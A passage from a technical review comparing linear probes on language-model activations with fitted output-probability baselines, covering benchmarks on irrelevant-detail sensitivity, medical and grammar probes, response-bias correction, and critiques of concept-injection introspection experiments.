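Comparing total information does not settle much, then. What matters in practice is how much a limited classifier can extract. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this by first choosing a family V of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing X is the average loss of the best classifier in the family, and usable information is the reduction in that loss:

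$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that classifier f gives to the correct label, and ∅ means that the classifier gets no input. This defines the ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow through processing. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing to its content but makes it far easier to classify. Similarly, the final state determines the entropy, but a linear classifier cannot compute it from that state because the calculation involves exponentials. Giving a linear probe the entropy as an extra input can therefore help it.

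Hewitt and colleagues (2021) extended the definition in *Conditional Probing*. For a baseline B, such as the output scores, and activations R, they measure

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

which is how much the loss falls when a classifier that already has the baseline also gets the activations. Suppose the output scores alone leave 0.80 bits of uncertainty about a yes/no label, and the activations alone also leave 0.80. If the two together leave 0.65, the activations add 0.15 bits. If they still leave 0.80, the activations add nothing. The separate results are the same in both cases, so a tie between a probe and a baseline does not show that they have picked up the same signal. In the 2023 experiments, for instance, averaging the probe's probabilities with GPT-J's own raised accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output.

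### Physics problems with an irrelevant number

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with fitted output scores on DECOY, a benchmark of 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions of one problem that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 36 J, all four times, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

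An algebra program certifies each family by solving the governing equation for the answer and checking that the irrelevant quantity does not appear in the solution. In 35 families, that quantity is plainly unrelated to the answer, such as the temperature of a wall. In 105, it has the same units as the answer, such as the torque of a separate machine. The other 15 restate a given quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW, and there the program checks that the conversion is exact. The correct answer is therefore the same across versions, so any difference in output must come from the model.

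The label for each family depends on the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer y*, compared with a fixed base version:

$$S = \max_{j \neq \text{base}} \big[\log p(y^* \mid x_{\text{base}}) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\big]$$

A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats, meaning that the answer's probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. The team fixed this threshold before training any probe. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 labelled families and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. Only 25 families were sensitive for both models.

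A user would not notice some of these drops. In one family, the correct answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m, and the irrelevant torque is 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m. Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer fell by about 10 nats, from −45.5 when the irrelevant torque was 3.5 N·m to −55.6 when it was 6.9 N·m. But even −45.5 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion billion, and Qwen answered all four versions incorrectly.

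The probe's input is the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. The team trained the probe on 134 families, used it to score the one left out, and repeated this for each of the 135 families in the comparison. Of these families, 70 were sensitive.

| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on whether the model answers correctly | 0.766 |
| Probe trained on sensitivity, layer 18 | 0.760 |
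| Fitted next-token entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine fitted measures of the output and the problem | 0.705 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Text of the model's reasoning | 0.599 |
| Input embeddings | 0.567 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.537 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe beats the input embeddings by 0.19 and the words of the prompt by 0.11, but it beats fitted entropy by only 0.033. For this reason, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar recommend a fitted output score as the default comparison. The probe's result is also hard to interpret because a probe trained without the sensitivity labels did at least as well, as the top line of the table shows. Questions on which a model is unstable are often just hard, but difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sensitivity probe still scored 0.738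 after the team removed what the correctness probe could explain.

### How many families would settle it

To check whether a lead of 0.033 could be due to chance, the team used a paired bootstrap. They drew 135 families at random from the original 135, with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They calculated both AUROCs on that draw and recorded the difference. After 10,000 draws, they took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Using the same draw for both AUROCs matters because a draw with many easy families raises both, so most of the effect cancels out of the difference.

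The interval ran from −0.074 to +0.141. The data are therefore compatible with a probe that is clearly better than entropy and with one that is somewhat worse. The half-width is 0.1075, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of families. For an observed lead of 0.033 to have an interval that just excludes zero, the benchmark would need about

$$n \approx 135 \times \left(\frac{0.1075}{0.033}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ families}$$

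Even that is a weak design. If the true lead is 0.033, the observed lead will fall below it in about half of all such studies, and those studies will be inconclusive. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the interval plus 0.84 for the power). The standard error with 135 families is 0.1075/1.96, or about 0.055, so

$$n \approx 135 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.055}{0.033}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}900 \text{ families}$$

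By the same arithmetic, 135 families give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. These estimates assume that new families vary as much as the old ones. In DECOY, 71% of families share a template with another family, and adding more problems from the same templates would help less than the formulas suggest.

The interval also does not account for the choice of layer. The probe's 0.760 is the best result from 28 layers, on the same families that the team used for the comparison. A separate run testing other thresholds gave 0.731 at the same threshold of 0.5 nats. The difference of 0.029 between the two runs is almost as large as the probe's lead over entropy.

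Which predictor does better depends on the measure. The probe had the better Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25. But when the threshold was set to flag 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%.

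### What the activations added

The test closest to conditional probing added the activations to a classifier that already had the nine measures, which include entropy, the log-probability of the correct answer and prompt length. Its AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to +0.137, which just includes zero. The baseline of 0.705 is also too low, because entropy alone reached 0.727. With so few families, the extra measures probably added more noise than signal. The full classifier beats entropy alone by 0.045.

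All these comparisons are somewhat circular, because the label is itself a difference between output probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from its activations, so we should expect the activations, like the output scores, to predict the label to some degree. One of the nine measures, the average log-probability of the correct answer, even uses the quantities that define the label, and nobody could calculate it without knowing the correct answer. The result can show that the model's confidence is unstable, but not that the activations contain a judgement about physics that is missing from the output.

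The circularity also limits how much work the probe saves. The main version averages activations from four prompts, and anyone who ran those prompts and had the correct answer could calculate the label directly. A probe that uses only one of the prompts is more useful as an early warning, and it scored 0.747 at layer 16.

Tests on new material gave little support for a general signal. The team built 15 more families after training and scored them with a fixed probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.820. This fell to 0.667 among the five families with a distractor in the answer's units and 0.688 among the ten with restated units. Families with restated units were more often sensitive and got higher probe scores, so the probe could do well on the combined set by detecting the type of problem. Its confident mistakes fit this explanation, such as giving an Ohm's law family a 97% probability of being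 sensitive when that family's largest drop was zero.

In the hardest test, the team held out whole areas of physics, such as mechanics or thermodynamics, and the probe scored 0.750. When they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the average score was 0.734, so the real result was not distinguishable from the shuffled ones (p = 0.368). Shuffled labels should give an average near 0.5, and the team does not explain why theirs was so much higher. Until someone explains this, the test is not good evidence for or against transfer to a new area of physics.

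### Knocking out four attention heads

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar also looked for the cause of the sensitivity. In 20 strongly sensitive families with distractors in the answer's units, they knocked out four attention heads (components that work in parallel within an attention layer) at layer 16 of Qwen. They measured the fall in S as a fraction of its original value, which they call recovery, so a recovery of 1 means the drop has gone.

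| Intervention | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Knockout of four heads at layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Random changes of the same size at the same place | 0.021 |
| The same knockout at layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from a stable family that also has a distractor | 0.590 |

As a sixth control, they checked for general damage. Accuracy on 40 other families went from 0.700 to 0.713, so the knockout did not simply break the model. Head 11 alone produced nearly all of the effect. The comparison with random changes is convincing, because the knockout had a larger effect than they did on all 20 families. The other controls are less convincing. Activations from a stable family removed more than half of the average drop, and the team attributes only about 68% of head 11's effect specifically to sensitivity.

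A recovery of 1.87 is also too high. If S was originally 2 nats, it becomes −1.74, so the correct answer is now more probable with any of the other irrelevant values than with the base value. The model still responds to a detail that it should ignore, but in the opposite direction. Because S counts only drops, the family is still labeled as fixed. Capping each family's recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.969 but hides the overshoot.

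The effect carried over to five families with an unrelated quantity, but recovery was below 0.35 in four of the five families with restated units. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama 3.1 8B (interval −3.5 to +6.7).

The knockout is evidence that these heads contribute to one model's sensitivity. It does not show whether the probe is better than entropy, because the heads come before both the probe's layer and the output. It also does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. When the team added that direction at twice its normal scale to the activations for 30 stable families, only 37% crossed the threshold.

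### Medical questions

The labels in Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, avoid this circularity because they come from an exam's answer key. The team paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and with a wrong one, then had another model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They asked four open models from 2024 and 2025 whether each answer was medically correct, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the question.

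On textbook prose, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.733 for the smallest model to 0.802 for Llama 3 8B. Averaged over the four styles, the probe beat agreement among samples by 0.06 to 0.11 and entropy by 0.13 to 0.31. Its lead over P(True) was smaller, at 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models (2 and 4 billion parameters). On the two larger models (7 and 8 billion), the probe and P(True) scored within 0.01 of each other.

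None of these baselines was fitted. Fitting would not have changed much for entropy, since reversing the order would only raise its AUROC for Llama 3 8B from 0.46 to about 0.54. A classifier that combined entropy, agreement and P(True) might have beaten each of them alone. The probe also had an advantage because the team used the test questions to pick its best layer for each model and style.

The tie with P(True) makes more sense when one writes P(True) in terms of the final state h, ignoring a rescaling step:

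$$\log \frac{P(\text{True})}{1 - P(\text{True})} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

The vectors u are the output layer's weights for the two tokens, so P(True) is also a linear readout of a hidden state, with weights from the model's own training. On the larger models, the probe needed 800 labelled statements to match P(True), which needed none. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto still see an advantage in the probe because it needs only one pass through the model, before the model generates any answer. But P(True) also needs only one pass, since the logits for the first token exist before the model generates that token. On the two larger models, changing the style also lowered P(True)'s score less than the probe's, by 0.063 against 0.095.

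When the team applied the probe to questions from a different medical exam, its AUROC fell by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting some of those questions in the format of the first exam did not help. By elimination, the team suspects that the drop comes from how the second exam's wrong answers were written. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) make this plausible in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They trained truth probes on 12 models and then cut off the information flowing from the key words of each question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, but others stayed the same, even when the researchers deleted the question and gave the model only the answer. A probe can evidently judge some answers without the question, and any advantage it gains that way may disappear when the wrong answers come from a different source.

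### Early in an answer

Output probabilities are a weaker baseline while a model is still reasoning. They describe only the next token, which may just restate part of the question. The activations at that point can also hold information the model will use much later.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The tasks were artificial logic puzzles with the answers true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test left out attempts that had stated an answer by then. The output baseline was a classifier trained on the average and the lowest log-probability of those tokens.

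| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Activations | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599 logic puzzles, log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 1,164 harder puzzles, log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| The same puzzles, log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| 2,000 school maths problems, log-probabilities and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

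The log-probabilities alone were barely better than guessing, and adding the activations helped a lot. Most of that gain disappeared once the baseline included simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof. This baseline is hard to beat because it also includes which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question. For the maths problems, it also used 96 tokens instead of 48.

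The method of combining the inputs also changed between the second and third rows. The original method compressed 24,576 activation entries together with a few output scores. In an earlier set of questions, the output scores received about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined classifier was effectively the probe alone. That is why the last two scores are identical in the first two rows. The revised method compresses only the activations and adds the other measures afterwards. Any test of what activations add to a baseline can have the same problem, because the activations have thousands of entries and the baseline has only a few.

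Comparing two attempts at the same puzzle controls for difficulty. In 73 such pairs from the harder puzzles, each with one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74%. The log-probabilities and question features did so in 52%, which is close to chance. The probe therefore outperformed the output scores, but it did not outperform a classifier that used only the words of the puzzle and the first 48 tokens, which was right in 75% of the pairs. On the maths problems, the probe was right in 53% of the pairs, with an interval that included chance.

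The probe's advantage over the model's output also depends on using it early. Once the model had finished four attempts at each question, a baseline could use the attempts' agreement, length and log-probabilities, along with the question features. The early probe then didn't measurably help decide which answers to accept. It could still help stop an unpromising attempt before the model uses more computation on it.

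### Grammar and probability

Grammar is the clearest case where a probe and an output probability measure different things. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", although the verb should be "is". A grammatical sentence about something unusual may be much less likely to occur than such an error, because the probability of a sentence reflects its meaning, length and word frequency as well as its grammar.

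Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary English sentences from copies with random words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They tested it on sentences from standard collections of grammaticality judgements and compared it with the same model's length-normalised log-probability. Across six open models from 2024 and 2025, the probe did better on the English collections. It also transferred to other languages without further training. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC in Swedish was 0.83, against 0.66 for log-probability. The corresponding scores were 0.70 and 0.56 in Italian, and 0.65 and 0.47 in Russian.

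The log-probability did better than the probe on one Dutch test, which pairs each grammatical sentence with an almost identical ungrammatical one. For Gemma 2 9B, the log-probability picked the grammatical sentence 86% of the time and the probe 84%, and the three other models tested on these pairs showed larger gaps in the same direction. The probe did better on similar pairs in English and Chinese. It also did better at ranking all the Dutch sentences together, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.63. The two sentences in a pair have nearly the same meaning and vocabulary, so the difference in their log-probabilities mostly reflects grammar. Between unrelated sentences, the difference also reflects everything else that affects probability, such as word frequency. A fitted baseline that corrected the log-probability for word frequency could therefore narrow the probe's lead, but Wang and colleagues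 did not test one.

The log-probability did better than the probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one describes something implausible. If the probe were only a noisy copy of the log-probability, it should have done worse on both tasks. The rank correlation between the two scores was also modest, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the collection.

The activations still contain much of the information in the log-probability, since a linear map from the last token's activation accounted for 51% to 68% of its variation. Adding the log-probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve detection of ungrammatical sentences. For this task, the probe had apparently already extracted most of what the log-probability could contribute and separated it from plausibility, which a single probability cannot do.

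## Can a shift towards one answer look like an internal ability?

Output probabilities can also reflect a response bias, a preference for one answer regardless of the question. Such a bias can hide a model's knowledge. If the experiment pushes the model towards the answer that counts as correct, the bias can also look like an ability the model doesn't have.

### Correcting a preference for one answer

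In a yes/no or multiple-choice test, researchers compare the log-probabilities of the options c after a question x. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the bias by replacing the question with an empty input such as "N/A" and keeping the rest of the prompt. The corrected score is

$$\tilde{s}_c(x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log \bar{p}(c \mid \text{empty})$$

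where p̄ is the average probability of option c over several empty inputs. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60 on some question, but 0.20 and 0.70 on the empty inputs. The corrected scores are 0.41 for "Yes" and −0.15 for "No", so the answer changes to "Yes".

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate the bias from real questions instead. They take n questions of the same kind, with equal numbers for each correct answer, and subtract the average log-probability of each option:

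$$\tilde{s}_c(x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c \mid x_i)$$

The balance of answers in the calibration questions matters because, if 90% of them were "yes", the average would reflect real knowledge as well as bias, and subtracting it would remove both. With two options, the correction only moves the threshold, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Swapping the order of the options needs no other questions. Let D be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", and assume that it is the sum of a preference d for the content of one option and a preference b for the letter A. With the first content under A, D₁ = d + b. After the swap, D₂ = −d + b, so

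$$d = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}$$

If D₁ is 2.5 and D₂ is 0.5, the model answers "A" both times, but removing the letter bias of 1.5 leaves a preference of 1.0 for the first content. A yes/no question has no order to swap, although a researcher can replace the words with numbers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a prompt in which 1 means "no" and 2 means "yes". This removes any preference for the word "yes", but removing a preference for the number 2 would also require reversing the numbers.

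Bhatt and Ivanova tested their correction on 12 open models from 2024 and 2025, using ten datasets. These contained 6,600 yes/no questions, 12,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 12,000 four-option exam questions. The researchers measured bias as half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies of the model's answers and those of the correct answers. If half the correct answers are "yes" and a model says "yes" 20% of the time, its bias is 0.3. All the models leaned moderately towards "no". A calibration set of 100 questions gave stable results, and larger sets added little.

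The table gives results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two worked examples in the prompt. Batch calibration, a 2024 method, resembles RBCorr but averages over the test questions without using their correct answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr | Bias before and after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (yes/no) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | 0.410, 0.009 |
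| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | 0.203, 0.009 |
| Sentence entailment, SNLI (3 options) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 | 0.333, 0.111 |
| Science exams (4 options) | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.146, 0.038 |

On reading comprehension, the base model gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. Its instruction-tuned version scored 86.6%, almost 28 points higher than the base model, so instruction tuning seemed to improve comprehension. After correction for response bias, the two versions scored 87.9% and 88.7%, so the bias accounted for nearly all of the gap. On the exam questions, where the bias was small, removing it barely changed the accuracy.

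Empty inputs are a less reliable guide to the bias. Corrections based on them lowered accuracy by about 10 points or more on all four groups of exam questions. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova had tried an even emptier input that contained only the start-of-text marker. On one dataset, this reversed the average bias but left it about as large as before.

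Bias also depends heavily on the setting. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one setting to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Transfers succeeded 22% of the time between datasets, and 10% of the time between models or prompt formats. A bias estimate from one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

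All these methods correct for a preference that exists before the experiment begins. If the researcher's intervention creates the preference, subtracting a score measured before the intervention won't remove it.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their own activations. He computed a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by comparing activations with and without it. He then added the vector to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In Lindsey's examples, the model claimed to detect a thought at the start of its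 reply, before the injection had produced any text from which it could have inferred the concept.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They put a short sentence in the prompt, added a concept vector only to the activations of that sentence's tokens, and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They tested ten concepts, including dust, trumpets, betrayal and recursion, at eight layers and five strengths, and recorded the difference D between the logits of "YES" and "NO".

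Without an injection, D was −3.96, which corresponds to a 2% probability of "YES" if "YES" and "NO" are the only possible answers. To correct for this bias towards "NO", they subtracted −3.96 from D in every injected trial. Adjusted accuracy reached 97.3% for the strongest injection at layer 0, compared with 50% by chance.

That accuracy describes movement, not answers, because the adjustment counts any rise in D as a detection. The average rise in this setting was 3.19, which took D from −3.96 to −0.77 and the probability of "YES" from 2% to about 32%. On average, the model still answered "no". (Each setting had 100 trials, so a simple share of correct trials would be a whole percentage. The paper does not explain how it arrives at 97.3%.)

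As a control, Hahami and colleagues kept the injection but asked factual questions whose answer is "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" If the model had detected the injection, D should have risen only for the detection question. In the setting with 97.3% accuracy, D rose by 3.22 on the factual questions and by 3.19 on the detection question. The table shows the average shifts over all five strengths.

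| Injection layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on the factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average, so this experiment provides no evidence that the model detects anything. Hahami and colleagues' description of the effect as a push towards "yes" on any question fits only the early layers. From layer 8 onwards, the average shift was slightly towards "no" on both kinds of question.

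*Introspection or entropy?*, a separate set of experiments on open models, also found that injection raised the "YES" logit on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The cause is less clear. Victor Godet, a physicist who had tested small models, proposed in *Introspection or confusion?* that strong injections drive D towards zero whatever the question. If D started at −10, a constant shift of 3.19 would move it to −6.8, but shrinking it in the proportion that takes −3.96 to −0.77 would move it to −1.9. Questions whose answer is "yes" would distinguish the two explanations even better, because a constant shift raises D on them and shrinkage lowers it. Hahami and colleagues used only questions whose answer is "no" and did not report where D started on them.

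Their two sets of shifts also agree surprisingly closely for prompts with such different content. Separate results for each factual question would help check this.

### Finding the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues also designed two tests in which a general preference for "yes" cannot help the model. In the first, they listed ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and compared the logits of the ten numbers. They moved the injection through all ten positions without changing the text, so a model that always preferred one number or one sentence would score 10% on average. With an injection at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time. With injections at layer 11 or later, it did no better than chance.

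The second test made an injection into each of two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked the model which injection was stronger. The team then swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first sentence would cancel out, as it does when swapping options. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model reached 83% for injections at layer 3, but averaged 47% for injections between layers 15 and 30.

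Both scores are the best among many settings. Choosing the best setting cannot explain a result as far from chance as 88%, but the model succeeds only in a narrow range of settings. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across a wide range of layers and strengths. It averaged 16.8% at finding the sentence among ten and 44.1% at comparing strengths.

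The tests rule out a bias towards "yes", but the injection could instead bias the model towards the number of the injected sentence. An added vector makes the sentence's tokens unusual, and unusual tokens can attract attention. When the team injected a vector at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. The model may then be more likely to answer almost any question with that sentence's number. The team did not run the obvious control, which is to keep the injection and ask the model to pick the longest sentence, or any sentence at all. If the model still picked the injected one, the original test would have measured which sentence stands out.

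The prompt also makes the task easier by beginning the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model never has to decide whether there was one. Hahami and colleagues call the result partial introspection but attribute it to the general-purpose mechanisms that process ordinary text. The data show that the location of an injection affects the model's choice of number. Calling this introspection requires evidence that the effect is specific to questions about injections. The factual questions in the yes/no experiment tested for this.

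Godet was sceptical until he found that localisation worked in small models. He suspects that models have difficulty putting the detection into words. That could explain why a model locates an injection but denies it when asked directly. However, a model that tended to answer with the number of a conspicuous sentence would produce the same pattern.

### Why controls should use logits

Hahami and colleagues compared their questions in logits. Many other studies compare the change in the probability of "yes", which can make a general shift look specific to one question. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, the probability of "yes" is σ(D), where σ is the function that turns a probe's score into a probability. The curve of σ is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The table shows the effect of adding 3 logits to four different questions.

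| D before | "Yes" before | "Yes" after adding 3 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.09% | 0.09 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 26.9% | 25.1 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 61.2 |
| +10 | 99.995% | 99.9998% | 0.004 |

If the question about injected thoughts starts at −1 and the factual control at −10, a plot of probabilities will show a large effect on the first and no visible effect on the second, even though the injection shifted both by the same amount. So when researchers measure probabilities, questions with more obvious answers make weaker controls.

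Counting a model's written answers has the same limitation. When D is −7, the model would say "yes" about once in 1,000 answers, so a few dozen samples would probably show no change. A better control question starts at about the same D as the detection question. The controls should also include questions whose answer is "yes", to distinguish a constant shift from a pull towards zero.

### The controls in *Latent Introspection*

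Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, report that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, can detect a concept vector injected earlier in a conversation. They added the vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange, and removed it before asking about an injected thought. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any effect had to come from the results the model had stored for the earlier tokens.

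When they asked only the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this added text, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. To check for a general bias, they applied the same injections to four kinds of control question.

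| Questions | Example | "Yes" before injection | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 0.8% | 39.1 |
| 16 with the answer "no" | Can humans breathe underwater? | About 0% | Under 0.2 |
| 8 with the answer "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | About 100% | Under 0.2 |
| 6 with no settled answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 |
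| 4 "confusing" questions | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 |

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude from control questions with clear answers that the injection does not produce a general preference for "yes". They plot the shifts in logits in an appendix, but their argument relies on percentage points. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is roughly 4.4 logits (the percentages are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, so the conversion is not exact). The same shift would raise the probability of "yes" on a control question by less than 0.2 percentage points if it started below about 1 in 40,000. A model could easily be that sure that humans cannot breathe underwater. On the control questions whose correct answer is "yes", the probability has no room to rise.

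The six questions with no settled answer are a better test if the model is undecided about each of them. A shift of 4.4 logits would raise a question from 50% to 99%. But an average of 50% can also come from three questions near 0% and three near 100%, none of which would move much. If only one of the six started at 50%, the same shift would raise the average by 8 points, which matches the largest change the team observed. The small change is good evidence against a general shift if most of the questions started near 50%.

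Answers to the confusing questions shifted much more than answers to the other controls, and in several conditions more than answers to the detection question. A general shift would produce this pattern, because a question the model often gets wrong starts nearer the middle. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest instead that injection may interact with uncertainty. With only four questions, an average rise of 25.8 points could mean a moderate change in all of them or a complete reversal in one. Listing D for each question before and after the injection would resolve much of this ambiguity.

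Some of the other results do not have this problem. When a poetic text about attention replaced the explanatory document, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one. A constant push towards "yes" would have raised the rate. The drop also counts against reliable detection, since "yes" was the correct answer when there was an injection.

The effect of injection also reversed direction in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from 2024. Without a document, injection raised the probability of "yes" by 50.5 points. With the explanatory document, the model's answer was "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection, and the reported accuracy implies that injection lowered this to about 73%. Godet's account predicts a fall when the starting rate is that high. For this model, at least, confusion may explain more of the result than detection does.

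Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect. Over 16 kinds of prompt, the average rise was 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Percentage points are a fair measure here because the question and its starting value are the same in both cases. The result rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would produce the larger rise. It does not show that the model recognises the concept vectors, since meaningful vectors could affect later layers more and so create a stronger bias.

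The best evidence against a simple preference for "yes" comes from a test in which the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list. The team shuffled the list, so a preference for a particular number couldn't raise accuracy either. They read the model's choice by applying the output layer to an activation two layers before the output, a technique called the logit lens. With the explanatory document, accuracy averaged about 30% over nine concepts, compared with 11% for guessing.

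The model still favoured some concepts over others. It chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which that was the injected concept, but also in 43% of all trials, and it almost never chose "bread". Its above-chance accuracy does show that information about the concept remained after the vector was removed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the stored representation could make the matching option more likely without any process that monitors the model's own states. They also found the most information about concepts under a prompt where yes/no detection was at chance, so recovering the concept is not evidence that the model detected an injection.

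### Do larger models escape the bias?

Lindsey had asked factual questions with the answer "no" while injecting concepts into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Hahami and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that introspection appears only in larger models. But Lindsey's control relied on the models' written answers, which would not reveal a shift towards "yes" on questions where the model strongly favoured "no" to begin with. He also required the model to name the concept, which a bias towards "yes" alone cannot explain. However, Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an injection can cause a correct report without the model being aware of the injection. Adding a vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about oceans, so a model that had said "yes" for any reason would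 often go on to name the right concept.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested these possibilities on Qwen3-235B (2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024), using 821 concepts. Detection rates varied by layer and peaked at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama, counting only coherent replies. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

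They also asked 20 factual and personal questions under injection. Most questions that normally got a "no" still did, but in 22.7% of trials Qwen said that it had a special interest in fruits, and in 11.2% Llama said that snakes have eyelids. Two questions to which Qwen normally answered "yes" fell to 54.0% and 51.5%, close to the even split that a pull towards zero would produce.

Unlike most controls on large models, theirs included a comparison on the right scale. They used the logit lens to track the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" through the layers. D is the logarithm of this ratio. Even in trials where the model went on to deny an injection, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without one, which is an increase in D of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. (An appendix gives much larger factors.) On the control questions, injection mostly lowered the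 ratio. This is good evidence that the large models, unlike Llama 3.1 8B, do not simply shift towards "yes" on every question.

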